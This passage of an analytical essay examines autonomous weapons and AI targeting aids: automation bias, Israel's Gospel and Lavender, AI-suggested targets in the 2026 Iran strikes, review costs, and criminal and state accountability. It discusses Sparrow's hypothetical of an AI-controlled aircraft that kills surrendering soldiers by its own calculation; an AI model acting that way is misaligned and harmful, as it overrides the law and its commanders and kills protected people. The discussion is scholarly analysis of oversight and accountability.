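These experiments mostly measure how bad advice affects people. A defender can fairly object that real systems don't give random advice, and that a team may make fewer mistakes overall even if its human member defers too much.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required making a decision rather than creating something. Teams tended to gain when the person alone was better than the machine, and to lose when the machine alone was better.

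The pattern makes sense because a person who is good at a task can often tell which of the machine's suggestions are bad, while someone who is worse at it than the machine will sometimes overrule correct advice and sometimes accept wrong advice. Most of the experiments had nothing to do with weapons, and they used AI systems from before the middle of 2023, so the averages can't predict how well a current targeting team would do. The experiments do show that pairing a person with a machine is not enough to combine their strengths.

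The right comparison depends on the objection. If critics object that armies kill too many civilians, the team should be compared with the people who choose targets now, and the average result favours the team. Heller (2023) makes this point against critics who assume an ideal human decision-maker who does not exist. People also make serious targeting mistakes without any AI system. In 2015, US forces with poor intelligence mistook a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz for a Taliban target and attacked it without positively identifying the building, killing 42 people (Madison, McDowell and colleagues, 2025).

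Teams are harder to defend when the comparison is with the machine alone. If a weapon became better than people at recognising lawful targets, a human approver could make its targeting less accurate. The Ministry of Defence raised the possibility that some highly automated weapons might comply with distinction and proportionality better than people, which could make it hard for a state to justify not using them. A defender of the team would then need a reason for keeping the person that doesn't depend on the person being more accurate. One such reason is that Article 57, on one reading, requires a person's judgement. Another is the moral case against leaving the decision to a machine.

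### Lavender, the Gospel and the strikes on Iran

Armies already use software to propose targets. These systems are decision aids, not autonomous weapons, because a person decides whether to act on each recommendation. They provide evidence about human approval, the feature that is supposed to make a human-machine team acceptable, but not about how well an autonomous weapon would perform.

Israel's Gospel system analyses intelligence and recommends targets. Shany's *Red Herring, Meaningful Human Control and the Autonomous Weapons Systems Debate* reports a claim by Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, that the system produced about 100 targets a day in Gaza in May 2021. Human analysts had previously produced about 50 a year. The army says the system makes attacks more accurate and reduces harm to civilians. Critics say its rapid introduction turned the people it targeted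 into test subjects.

Shany thinks a person's approval of such recommendations may be perfunctory, for two reasons besides automation bias. The analysis may be too fast and complex for anyone to review, and wartime organisations press their members to act quickly. He concludes that governments focus too much on autonomous weapons as a category, when nominally human-controlled systems raise many of the same problems and are already widely used. He is right about the overlap, but when a person approves targets, an army can give that person more time or better information without changing the weapon. It doesn't have that option when a weapon attacks without anyone's approval.

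The most disputed case is Lavender, another Israeli system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza, and that officers treated its output almost as an order. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said the army had checked a sample of Lavender's results and knew that about 10% were wrong.

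The army denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of the law and the army's directives.

Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without records of what the analysts did. Some of it may be about words, since a database that combines intelligence could still produce a score, but the important conflict is over the independent examination. If the officers are right, a 10% error rate means that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked, although the army did not attack everyone on it. Checking only a person's sex would remove women from the list but leave nearly all the men, including the civilians.

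The officers' account also describes a problem of pace and procedure more than one of automation bias. Somebody set a pace and a procedure that made 20-second checks normal, the kind of decision higher up that *What is Human in Judgment?* warns about. Even an officer with perfectly calibrated trust in the software would have had too little time to find its mistakes.

Less is known about the 2026 strikes on Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who headed US Central Command, confirmed in March that American forces were using several AI tools to sift large amounts of data, and said that people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot. The Washington Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that the military's Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's Claude model, had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. Neither account shows how long people spent reviewing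 each proposed target or how many they rejected, so the public cannot tell whether they weighed each decision or routinely approved what the software suggested.

### Training, interface design and slower procedures

Defenders of human-machine teams reply that over-reliance is a fault in how armies use the machines, and that armies can correct it. Some of the remedies they propose are better supported by evidence than others.

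The UK Ministry of Defence emphasised training most. It wanted operators to practise with the actual systems, against thinking opponents, until they knew what the software was bad at. The comparison between the military academy and the public is consistent with this, and Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that the training has to go beyond the basics. But Hawley found that the role automation leaves to people can be difficult to prepare for and to perform. Training of the kind the Patriot crews received will not reduce over-reliance. To do that, training has to expose people to the machine's failures so that they learn when to doubt it.

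Changing the machine's appearance seems to achieve little. In the online experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, participants changed their identification in 68% of disagreements with a talkative humanoid robot and in 65% of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box. Explanations are another popular remedy, but in the meta-analysis they made no significant difference to team performance. People can find an explanation persuasive even when the recommendation is wrong.

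Designs that force people to think first have done better. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several on 199 people planning healthy meals with AI advice. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, and others had to ask for it or wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants rated the most effective ones least favourably. An operator who finds a safeguard irritating may look for a way round it, especially in a hurry.

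Holbrook's participants also committed to an answer before they heard from the robot, but most still deferred to it. The results may differ because a person planning a meal can look at the ingredients again, whereas Holbrook's participants could not see the symbol again after it flashed past. If so, a forced pause in targeting would help only when the operator has something else to examine, such as earlier video of the same vehicle or a source that the software did not use.

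Slower procedures could supply that. American commanders already use confirmation briefings, which Madison and colleagues describe, to check whether subordinates understand a mission. The subordinates restate the commander's intent and explain their own plans before anyone acts. An army could likewise require an approver to state, without copying the machine's reasons, why the vehicle is a military objective and what civilians are nearby. Such briefings are well established between people, but that doesn't show they would catch a machine's errors. The proposal is sensible but still needs a trial like the one Buçinca ran on meals, with soldiers and realistic images.

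### The price of checking

Every remedy that works takes time, and speed is much of the reason for using the machine. Suppose the software proposes 100 targets and ten of them are wrong. The table compares three ways of reviewing all 100. The detection rates are invented, but the times show how much each review would slow the process.

| Review | Total time | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets rejected | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
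|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | None | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| 20 seconds each | 33 minutes | 9 | 1 | 9% |
| One hour each | 100 hours | 2 | 9 | 2% |

The 20-second review puts a person in the loop for every strike but barely changes the result, because an approver who rarely overrides the machine adds little. The one-hour review prevents eight mistaken attacks, but it takes 100 working hours and loses nine targets. Checking everything may therefore remove the speed that justified using the machine.

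According to War on the Rocks, if the Pentagon's human-machine teams perform poorly, its leaders might have to choose between letting AI act without human oversight and conceding an advantage to rivals with fewer scruples. ARI, an American advocacy group, wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions. Its paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) predicts that automation bias will be most intense in the same conditions that make autonomy most useful, such as fast decisions and lost communications.

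The dilemma is less severe for targets that will still be there tomorrow. At the rate Kohavi gave for the Gospel, 100 targets a day, 13 officers working eight-hour shifts could spend an hour reviewing each one. The army would still examine twice as many targets in a day as its analysts used to produce in a year. If it reviews each target in seconds instead, it is choosing to save on staff, and the speed of war does not require this. A full review might take days rather than an hour, though, in which case the software would save much less work.

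This solution is not available for moving vehicles. The ten munitions search for 40 minutes, so an hour spent on one tank would take longer than the whole search. More approvers would help up to a point. In British trials in 2016, operators could handle four or five systems at once as long as none needed concentrated attention, but when one did, they neglected the others. In other trials, one person could control a swarm of 80 or more aircraft if the display showed it as a single object. The swarm is manageable because the person no longer considers each aircraft separately, but this gives up the approval of individual targets that the team was supposed to provide.

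In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke argue that AI systems will increasingly direct teams of human soldiers. They compare such a team to a minotaur, which has a bull's head and a human body. Sparrow said in a podcast published by the U.S. Air Force that machines are becoming good at planning, while robots still struggle to empty a wastepaper basket. The machine's advice might come to have the moral force of orders. Scharre, replying to Sparrow, called the minotaur image compelling. It fits what Abraham's sources said about Lavender, but for armies in general it remains a prediction.

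A low rate of overrides does not prove that an army has reached that point. If the software were wrong once in 1,000 proposals, a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The share of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches is a better test, and an army can measure it. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by adding images of fake weapons to the X-ray pictures they examine. During exercises, an army could insert false targets into its list, with safeguards to ensure that none could lead to a strike, and count how many its reviewers reject at the pace it intends to keep in war. If they catch one in ten, the army knows before the fighting starts that human approval will not provide the check its lawyers expect.

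## Holding a person or a state responsible for an unlawful strike

Testing, limits and human approval make unlawful strikes less likely, but some will still happen. Defenders of autonomous weapons say that somebody will answer for such a strike, as with any other weapon. This responsibility can be moral or legal, and can fall on a person or a state. A commander may deserve moral blame without having committed a crime, and a state may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty.

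### Sparrow's three candidates

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) contains an earlier, philosophical version of the argument by elimination that Human Rights Watch and IHRC make. Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths it causes. He argues that an army that ignores this condition treats its enemies like vermin, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided on the killings and why. He considers a weapon unethical if there is typically nobody to blame for the deaths it causes, but not if this happens only in an occasional accident.

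Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signalled that they want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden, or that killing them would frighten others. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial when the aircraft does it.

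If the programmers warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, the army took on the risk when it used the machine anyway. Sparrow's deeper reason for excusing the programmers is that a machine that learns from experience may do things they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

The commander is a better candidate, because an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this is a good enough answer for existing weapons. But a more autonomous weapon is meant to choose its own targets, and the more the choice is the machine's own, the less fair it is to punish an officer for it.

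The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that a machine could be punished only if it could suffer in a way that people would take seriously. If it could, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and the army would lose its reason for sending machines to war.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are old enough to act on their own but too young to bear full responsibility. He expects sophisticated weapons to remain in the same position for the foreseeable future. An army that uses them must then either hold no one responsible for some deaths, which wrongs the victims, or punish an officer for something the officer could not control.

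The argument applies to fewer weapons than its title suggests. The ten munitions in the invented case compare sensor readings with a target profile and do not act on reasons of their own, so by Sparrow's reasoning their commander would still be responsible. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017), rejects his premise and concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". On this view, everything a weapon does can be traced to people, which may be right but does not identify which of them did something wrong.

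The comparison with child soldiers also suggests a reply to Sparrow. Recruiting children under 15 is a war crime, and few people would excuse a commander who armed children and sent them into a village on the grounds that he could not control them once they were there. He is at fault for releasing a danger he could not control. Sparrow could answer that this makes the commander responsible for sending the children, but not for the particular killings. The difference matters when the decision to deploy was reasonable. An officer who had good evidence that a weapon was safe, and used it where the risk was small, has done nothing blameworthy that could make any deaths it caused his fault.

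Sparrow accepted that human approval of every attack would avoid the problem for some time, although he expected fast combat and jammed communications to remove people from the decision. He also saw that approval might not be enough. A pilot who shoots down an aircraft because software has wrongly labelled it hostile has made the final decision, but using information the pilot had no time to check.

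### The chain of command

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by distributing responsibility across the military hierarchy instead of considering the three candidates separately. Developers are responsible for what results from a weapon's design, and officers and officials are responsible for the uses they allow and the limits they set. How much blame each deserves depends on what they contributed.

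This fits the Patriot shootings, in which the software, the training and the crews' decisions all played a part. It works less well if everyone acted reasonably. Suppose an analyst received a report of refugees and passed it on through the normal, slow channel, and the commander launched before the report arrived. The army as a whole had the information it needed, but it may be impossible to find one person who behaved badly enough to deserve punishment.

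In *Command Responsibility*, Miller, a US Army lawyer, proposes defining meaningful human control as the control commanders need to meet their existing duties. The weapon's design would have to let them understand what it can and cannot do, limit at least where and when it operates, and investigate anything unexpected it does. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for their forces' crimes if they "knew, or should have known" about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Miller would apply the same approach to what a weapon does.

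The doctrine applies at every level of command. If a commander misused a weapon because headquarters had overstated its reliability, the senior officer who failed to train subordinates properly may be at fault. The commander may also be at fault if the weapon's real limits were reasonably easy to discover.

Miller admits that an autonomous weapon may do something nobody could have foreseen, and that nobody would then be liable. He regards this as normal for military technology, since a satellite-guided bomb may also go astray because of an unexpected fault. He argues that it can happen only once, because the first accident makes the next one foreseeable. The commander must report the accident and have it investigated, and could be criminally liable for continuing to use the weapon without doing so.

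That is persuasive for a recurring fault, such as a defective part in a bomb's guidance system, but less so for software that has learned to recognise targets from examples. Investigators may establish why a munition mistook a dusty tractor for an armoured carrier without learning whether it would also mistake a bus at dusk. Ten munitions with the same fault could also make the same mistake in one afternoon, before anyone could learn from the first. Miller acknowledges that it is difficult to reconstruct why an AI system did something, and thinks that commanders who cannot obtain an explanation may have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

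The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a technical aid to accountability, a "responsibility advisor" built into a military robot. Before a mission, it would show the operator what force the robot was authorised to use and require the operator to accept responsibility explicitly. It would also record later decisions to override the robot's restrictions, so that investigators could see who had made them.

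Such records would help if they survive. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose a scoring system that gives full marks for auditing only if the weapon's user logs every action, keeps the logs and lets a body outside the unit review them. This is difficult for a loitering munition, which destroys its own memory when it hits something. It would have to transmit its record first, and jamming could prevent that. A signed acceptance also has limited legal effect, because it can prove that the operator received a warning but cannot establish the intent that a crime requires.

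### Intent and knowledge in criminal law

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person is usually criminally responsible only if they act with intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have held that this phrase requires virtual certainty, and that awareness of a risk is not enough.

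Two war crimes in Article 8 of the statute matter most here. The first is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* cites a 2008 ICC decision that requires direct intent for crimes of this kind, which in practice means that the attacker aimed at the civilians. The second is launching an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage. The proportionality rule of Additional Protocol I does not include the word "clearly", so an attack can break that rule without being a crime under the statute.

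Other courts have required less for a conviction. In a 2003 case about the siege of Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly. This difference could matter for autonomous weapons because the United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined the ICC. Their own courts are the most likely to try their soldiers, under whatever standard national law sets.

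Article 28 of the Rome Statute, on the responsibility of superiors, makes military commanders liable for crimes "committed by forces" under their command if they should have known about the crimes and did nothing, even if they did not intend them. But a munition has no intent, so it cannot commit a war crime. If it strikes refugees by mistake, there may be no crime that its commander failed to prevent. Article 28 would apply if a lieutenant deliberately sent the munition after refugees and the colonel ignored it, because the lieutenant is a subordinate who has committed a crime.

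Mako's article for the Lieber Institute argues that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because lawyers designed it for human hierarchies. But it also recommends the doctrine as a key mechanism for accountability, under which a commander who deployed a weapon with foreseeable and serious defects could be liable for a war crime. Article 28 of the Rome Statute does not currently support that, since it requires a crime by a subordinate. The recommendation makes more sense as a proposal for a new rule, or as an argument that the commander's own reckless decision should be a crime.

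Prosecutors would also have to connect the accused with the strike. Bo reports that lawyers disagree about whether an attack caused by a weapon's failure counts as the commander's act. The link is weaker still for a programmer who finished work on the software years earlier, perhaps before the war began.

### Four commanders and the refugee column

Suppose one of the ten munitions mistakes a tractor in the refugee column for an armoured carrier and kills the family on it. Legal responsibility for the deaths depends heavily on what the commander knew at launch.

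| The commander's state of mind | War crime under the Rome Statute? | Other liability of the commander | Breach of international law by the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that the munitions would hit the refugees | Yes, if the refugees were the target or the harm would clearly be excessive | War crime or murder under national law | Yes |
| Foresaw a serious risk and launched anyway | Probably not | War crime where recklessness is enough | Yes, if the expected harm was excessive or a feasible precaution was missing |
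| Should have known but did not check | No | Discipline, or an offence such as dereliction of duty | Yes, if checking was feasible |
| Could not have known | No | None | Probably not |

The weapon's autonomy does not excuse a commander who knew it would kill refugees. Someone who launches a weapon in order to kill refugees has attacked them, even if software picks out the individual tractor. If the commander wanted to destroy tanks near the column and knew that refugees would die too, the prosecution would have to prove that the harm was clearly excessive.

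The commander who foresaw a risk is the most troubling of the four. At the pessimistic error rate used earlier, there was a 78% chance of at least one mistaken strike with 300 civilian vehicles in the area. That is a very high risk but not a virtual certainty, so a commander who had read the test results, knew that the refugees were coming and launched anyway might escape conviction at the ICC. A court that accepted recklessness as sufficient for guilt could still convict.

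If the commander didn't know about the refugees but should have, perhaps because a report about them went unread, the attack may have broken the duty to take precautions without being a war crime. Similarly, after American forces attacked the hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. It maintained that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The attack involved a crewed aircraft, so people can be at fault without having committed a crime even when the weapon is not autonomous.

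If the commander could not have foreseen the harm and took every feasible precaution, the strike was probably a lawful accident. Critics define an accountability gap as requiring an unlawful result, so by their definition there is no gap in this case. Their objection is strongest when the commander foresaw the risk or failed to check for it. In both cases the commander is at fault but may not be liable under international criminal law. Governments could narrow this part of the gap by making it a serious offence to deploy an autonomous weapon recklessly or with gross negligence.

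### Heller and Bo on soldiers' mistakes

Heller thinks the objection holds autonomous weapons to a standard that nobody applies to soldiers. A soldier who attacks a civilian vehicle, honestly believing it is an enemy tank, commits no war crime. Neither does someone who launches a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. In his view, the accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one that already exists. He expects it to be smaller, because he thinks the machines will misidentify fewer targets.

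There are at least two ways to measure the gap, by the number of mistaken strikes that go unpunished or by the share that do. Suppose soldiers would make 20 mistaken strikes in a campaign and a court would convict someone for one of them, while autonomous weapons would make five, with no convictions. The number of unpunished strikes falls from 19 to five, but the share rises from 95% to 100%. Heller's argument concerns the number. A critic who believes that someone should be held responsible for every wrongful death may care more about the share, but would have to explain why one conviction justifies 15 additional mistaken strikes.

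Bo agrees that a gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. She attributes it to laws that mainly punish intended harm, governments that lack the will to pursue unintended harm, and the assumption that war will always involve some mistakes. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how responsibility disappears in an ordinary air strike. The person who estimates civilian casualties feels pressure from the commander to give a low figure, while the commander trusts the estimate. Each can blame the other, or the intelligence. AI adds people and steps to this process.

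She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison. Armies mostly use AI together with people, so many errors have both human and machine causes. Programmers decide what the software looks for, and the software then influences what an officer believes. There are no good statistics on how often people misidentify targets, so there is no reliable human error rate to compare with a machine's. The machine's rate comes from a sample of data and may not hold in a new war.

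Heller is right that a critic who accepts artillery cannot reject a weapon merely because some of its accidents will go unpunished. Bo's first point is a reason to hold people to account for both kinds of weapon, so it does not rebut this. Her second point is a stronger objection, since it removes the evidence for Heller's prediction that the gap will shrink. That objection is weaker for weapons like the ten munitions, which select targets without human involvement after launch, because testers can measure their errors separately, although they would still need figures for soldiers.

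Bo expects criminal law to change as people increasingly supervise machines. Prosecutors would more often accuse people of failing to act, for example by not stopping an attack, and courts would have to ask what risks the accused could foresee and understand. Courts could then hold a commander criminally responsible for knowingly taking a serious risk. The quality of the training and test results the commander received would also become central to the trial.

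### Accepting responsibility in advance

Some philosophers have tried to close the moral gap by having someone agree beforehand to bear responsibility. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a person of high standing could sign a "blank check" for whatever an autonomous weapon did, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard (2022) think that responsibility should not simply come with a rank, because the office-holder could become a scapegoat. Under their "moral gambit", each person who designs, develops or uses the weapon knows that it may behave unpredictably and voluntarily accepts moral responsibility for the consequences.

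Taddeo and Blanchard set demanding conditions for the gambit. People must be able to interpret how the weapon works, those who take the gambit must understand its risks, and the armed forces must keep records, carry out audits and provide a remedy for mistakes. Taddeo and Blanchard also restrict the gambit to non-lethal weapons, because anyone who takes it with a lethal weapon is betting with other people's lives. Even enemy soldiers, they argue, have accepted only that their opponents may kill them intentionally, not that they may die because someone lost a bet.

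This restriction would exclude the ten munitions, which attack vehicles with people inside. The moral gambit is therefore no defence of the weapons that cause the most concern, and Taddeo and Blanchard end up agreeing with Sparrow that using them is wrong.

In a reply, *A Moral Bind*, Chomanski (2023) accepts the restriction for the sake of argument but doubts the proposal would work even for non-lethal weapons. He argues that armed forces seldom impose consequences on their own members, so an officer might accept responsibility and face none. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake. Two senior commanders recommended that nobody be punished, and the defence secretary agreed. Chomanski also cites Amnesty International's finding that American commanders decided whether cases went to trial and had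 little reason to pursue those that might cast doubt on their own judgement.

His second, opposite worry is that if armed forces did punish people who lost the gambit, officers might refuse to use a weapon that would have saved lives. He compares them to officials at the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. One former official recalled that his team was ready to recommend a new form of insulin after four months. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but would not sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

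Chomanski concedes that soldiers may tolerate more risk than drug regulators. They are also blamed for inaction more often, since an officer who holds back a weapon and loses a town will have to explain why. As a military example, Chomanski cites United Nations peacekeepers, who remained reluctant to use force even after the UN gave them wider powers to protect civilians. Two international lawyers attribute this partly to fear of being penalised for acting. But peacekeepers are not defending their own country, so they may be a poor guide to how an army at war would behave. The Kabul case is closer to that situation, and it suggests that leniency is the more likely failure, at least in the United States.

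### Tracking, tracing and the moral crumple zone

In 2018, the philosophers of technology Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for meaningful human control, which specify when a person can properly be held responsible. Neither condition requires anyone to operate the weapon directly.

The tracking condition requires the weapon to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on them. The commander in the invented case wants to destroy armoured vehicles without killing civilians. A munition fails the condition if it strikes a tractor because its outline resembles an armoured carrier's. It also fails if it keeps searching after refugees arrive, when their arrival would have led the commander to call off the attack.

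The tracing condition requires that what the weapon does be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the weapon can do and what its use may cause, and recognise that others can legitimately hold them responsible. This is more demanding than finding somebody who signed an order. A tester may know how often the munition mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles but not where the army will send it, while the commander may know the area but not the error rate. In that case, neither meets the condition. The army could fix this fairly easily by giving commanders the error rates for conditions like those in the search area and training them to use the figures.

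The scoring system of Nayak and colleagues tries to turn this account into a number for cyber weapons, which attack computer systems. It gives a weight of 25% each to how well the state understands the weapon and how well it can predict the weapon's actions, 30% to the ability to override it, and 10% each to the time available and to auditing. The paper points out that a weapon with 0.60 for override and full marks on everything else would score 0.88 overall. That would pass in one of the paper's examples, where the pass mark is 0.875, even though the override score alone should be about 0.93. The weights are illustrative, but any average can let high scores hide a low one. An assessor therefore has to check each condition separately, because good records cannot make up for a commander who does not understand the weapon.

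The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite error, in which blame falls on a person who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. In a passage that Bo quotes, Elish observes that automated systems took over more and more control of aircraft, while the pilot remained responsible for the flight.

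The 2003 shooting down of the American F/A-18 may have had a similar aftermath. The Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, whereas Hawley blamed the training. The supervised version of the ten munitions could easily lead to another such case. Each alert gives the operator a 15-second window to veto, which signal delays reduce to 11 seconds. If ten alerts arrive together, the operator has 1.1 seconds to judge each. A court that blamed the operator for missing a veto would overlook the people who assigned ten munitions to one operator and set the 15-second window.

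A rule that the commander is always responsible for what the weapon does would therefore close the accountability gap only by creating moral crumple zones, in which people take the blame for failures they had little control over. The rule is fair if it encourages commanders to ask questions before launch and gives them the authority to refuse a weapon they do not understand. It is unfair if their superiors order them to use the weapon and withhold the test results. Investigators should first establish who understood the danger and could have reduced it, which may lead them to the officials who bought the weapon or approved its training.

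### What the state owes

The state is often easier to hold responsible than any individual. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001, the conduct of a state's organs, including its army, counts as the conduct of the state. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I also makes each party to a conflict responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations where appropriate.

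Mako writes for the Lieber Institute that an autonomous weapon's unpredictable actions become difficult to attribute to a state. Nayak and colleagues disagree, and their argument is stronger. If an army uses the weapon, Article 4 of the 2001 articles attributes the act to the state, whether a person or a machine carried it out. Nayak and colleagues write about cyber weapons, but the rule is general. Attribution is more likely to be difficult when a state supplies weapons to an armed group. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that financing and equipping a group and helping to plan its operations did not by themselves make the group's conduct attributable to the state. The state had to have effective control of the operation.

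A state is responsible for a strike only if the strike is attributable to it and breached one of its obligations. This is easier to establish than criminal guilt in one important respect, because a breach of the duty to take precautions does not generally require proof that any individual had a guilty mind. If the report about the refugees was somewhere in the army's system and a feasible procedure would have brought it to the commander in time, the state may have breached its duty even though no officer deserves punishment. But if the army took every feasible precaution, there is probably no breach, in which case the family on the tractor has no claim under existing law.

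Even a good claim may be hard to pursue. The victims usually depend on their own government to raise it. If they sue in their own country's courts, the foreign state can claim immunity. The International Court of Justice upheld that immunity in 2012, even for war crimes committed by German forces in the Second World War. Mako adds that victims may be unable to obtain the evidence if the weapon's design and training data are classified.

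The outcome can therefore depend on who the victims are. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and later $28 million for the damage to the building. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, but nobody faced trial. China had the diplomatic influence to press for these payments. In the same war, NATO aircraft killed civilians on a bridge at Varvarin. Their relatives sued Germany in German courts and lost.

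### War torts and payment without a guilty person

Rebecca Crootof, who proposed the minimum standard for human control, has suggested a way to compensate victims that does not require finding anyone guilty. In a 2016 article she argued that states should be liable for "war torts" when their autonomous weapons cause serious violations of the laws of war, even if no individual intended or could have foreseen them. A tort is a wrong for which the law requires compensation rather than punishment. In 2022 she extended the idea to all weapons, and to lawful attacks that harm civilians.

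Domestic law treats some dangerous activities this way. A company that uses explosives may have to pay for the damage they cause even if it was careful, because it chose to create the risk and benefits from it. In the invented case, the broader proposal would entitle the tractor family to compensation no matter which of the four commanders had launched the munitions. The family would have to show that the army's weapon had caused the deaths, but not what the commander knew.

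War torts could also make armies more careful. Having to pay for every mistaken strike would give the government a financial reason to test weapons thoroughly and keep them away from civilians. This effect may be weak for a rich state, whose payments could be small compared with the price of the weapons. The money would also come from taxpayers, not the officers who made the decisions. No court currently has general authority to hear such claims, and the states most likely to use autonomous weapons would have to consent to such a court.

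A government might also pay compensation quickly to avoid an investigation. If the commander had foreseen the danger or neglected to check for it, the payment would leave a person at fault in charge of the next attack. Crootof presents war torts as an addition to criminal law, not a substitute. A compensation scheme could protect the role of criminal law by requiring the state to investigate each strike and publish its findings, including who had approved the weapon and what they knew about its errors.

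Compensation does not close the accountability gap as critics define it, because the gap is the lack of a responsible person, and a payment by the state does not identify one. Nor would it satisfy Sparrow, who thinks respect for the dead requires somebody to accept responsibility for killing them. It does meet some of the needs that make the gap objectionable. The family would receive money, and a published investigation would also let them learn how the strike happened. If the investigation found that everyone had acted reasonably, a trial could offer the family more only by convicting an innocent person.

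## The wording on human control that states agreed in 2026

To decide who failed in their duty, courts and investigators need a rule about what people should have done. Governments have tried to write such a rule for autonomous weapons in the GGE, which works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. In September 2026 the group adopted "elements" for a possible instrument, including a requirement of control and human judgement over lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). States that disagree about what people must be able to do after launch all accepted this requirement.

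### From the 2019 principles to the December 2025 draft

In 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles. One requires that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Another calls for "human-machine interaction" that ensures compliance with international law. None requires a person to control the weapon itself.

In 2023 the parties gave the GGE three years to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it as talks went on. A November 2024 version already covered human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

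By December 2025 the central phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) called this necessary to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law, and listed measures that states should take:

- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessment of the legal obligations
- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
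- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable itself
- confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The phrase combined the word the United States preferred with the one campaigners preferred. Belgium later reminded the group that this was already a concession, because it and many others had started from "meaningful human control". In 2025 the United States also objected to the phrase, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It called the phrase a new term that IHL did not require, and opposed joining the two ideas "in a single package" because states would interpret the package differently. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that views were still sharply divided in March 2026,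 when several states wanted a binding requirement that covered a weapon's whole life cycle.

The chair circulated a draft report on 7 July and a revised one on 3 September, the fourth day of the final session, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026). Much of the argument between the two drafts concerned four linked paragraphs, which covered the applicable law, the need for control and judgement, the circumstances that affect them, and the measures that put them into practice.

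### Which word should come first

During the final session, the chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". The United Nations (2026) published an automatic transcript of an afternoon's debate on the change. The transcript is not an official record, but it shows what delegations thought was at stake.

Israel supported the new order, arguing that the old phrase, read as a single concept, suggested that people must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. It said that in practice people may exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom also supported the change, because armed forces use other controls besides human action, such as technical limits on where a weapon can fly. It considered it essential that people make the judgements the law requires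 and that control measures then put those judgements into effect.

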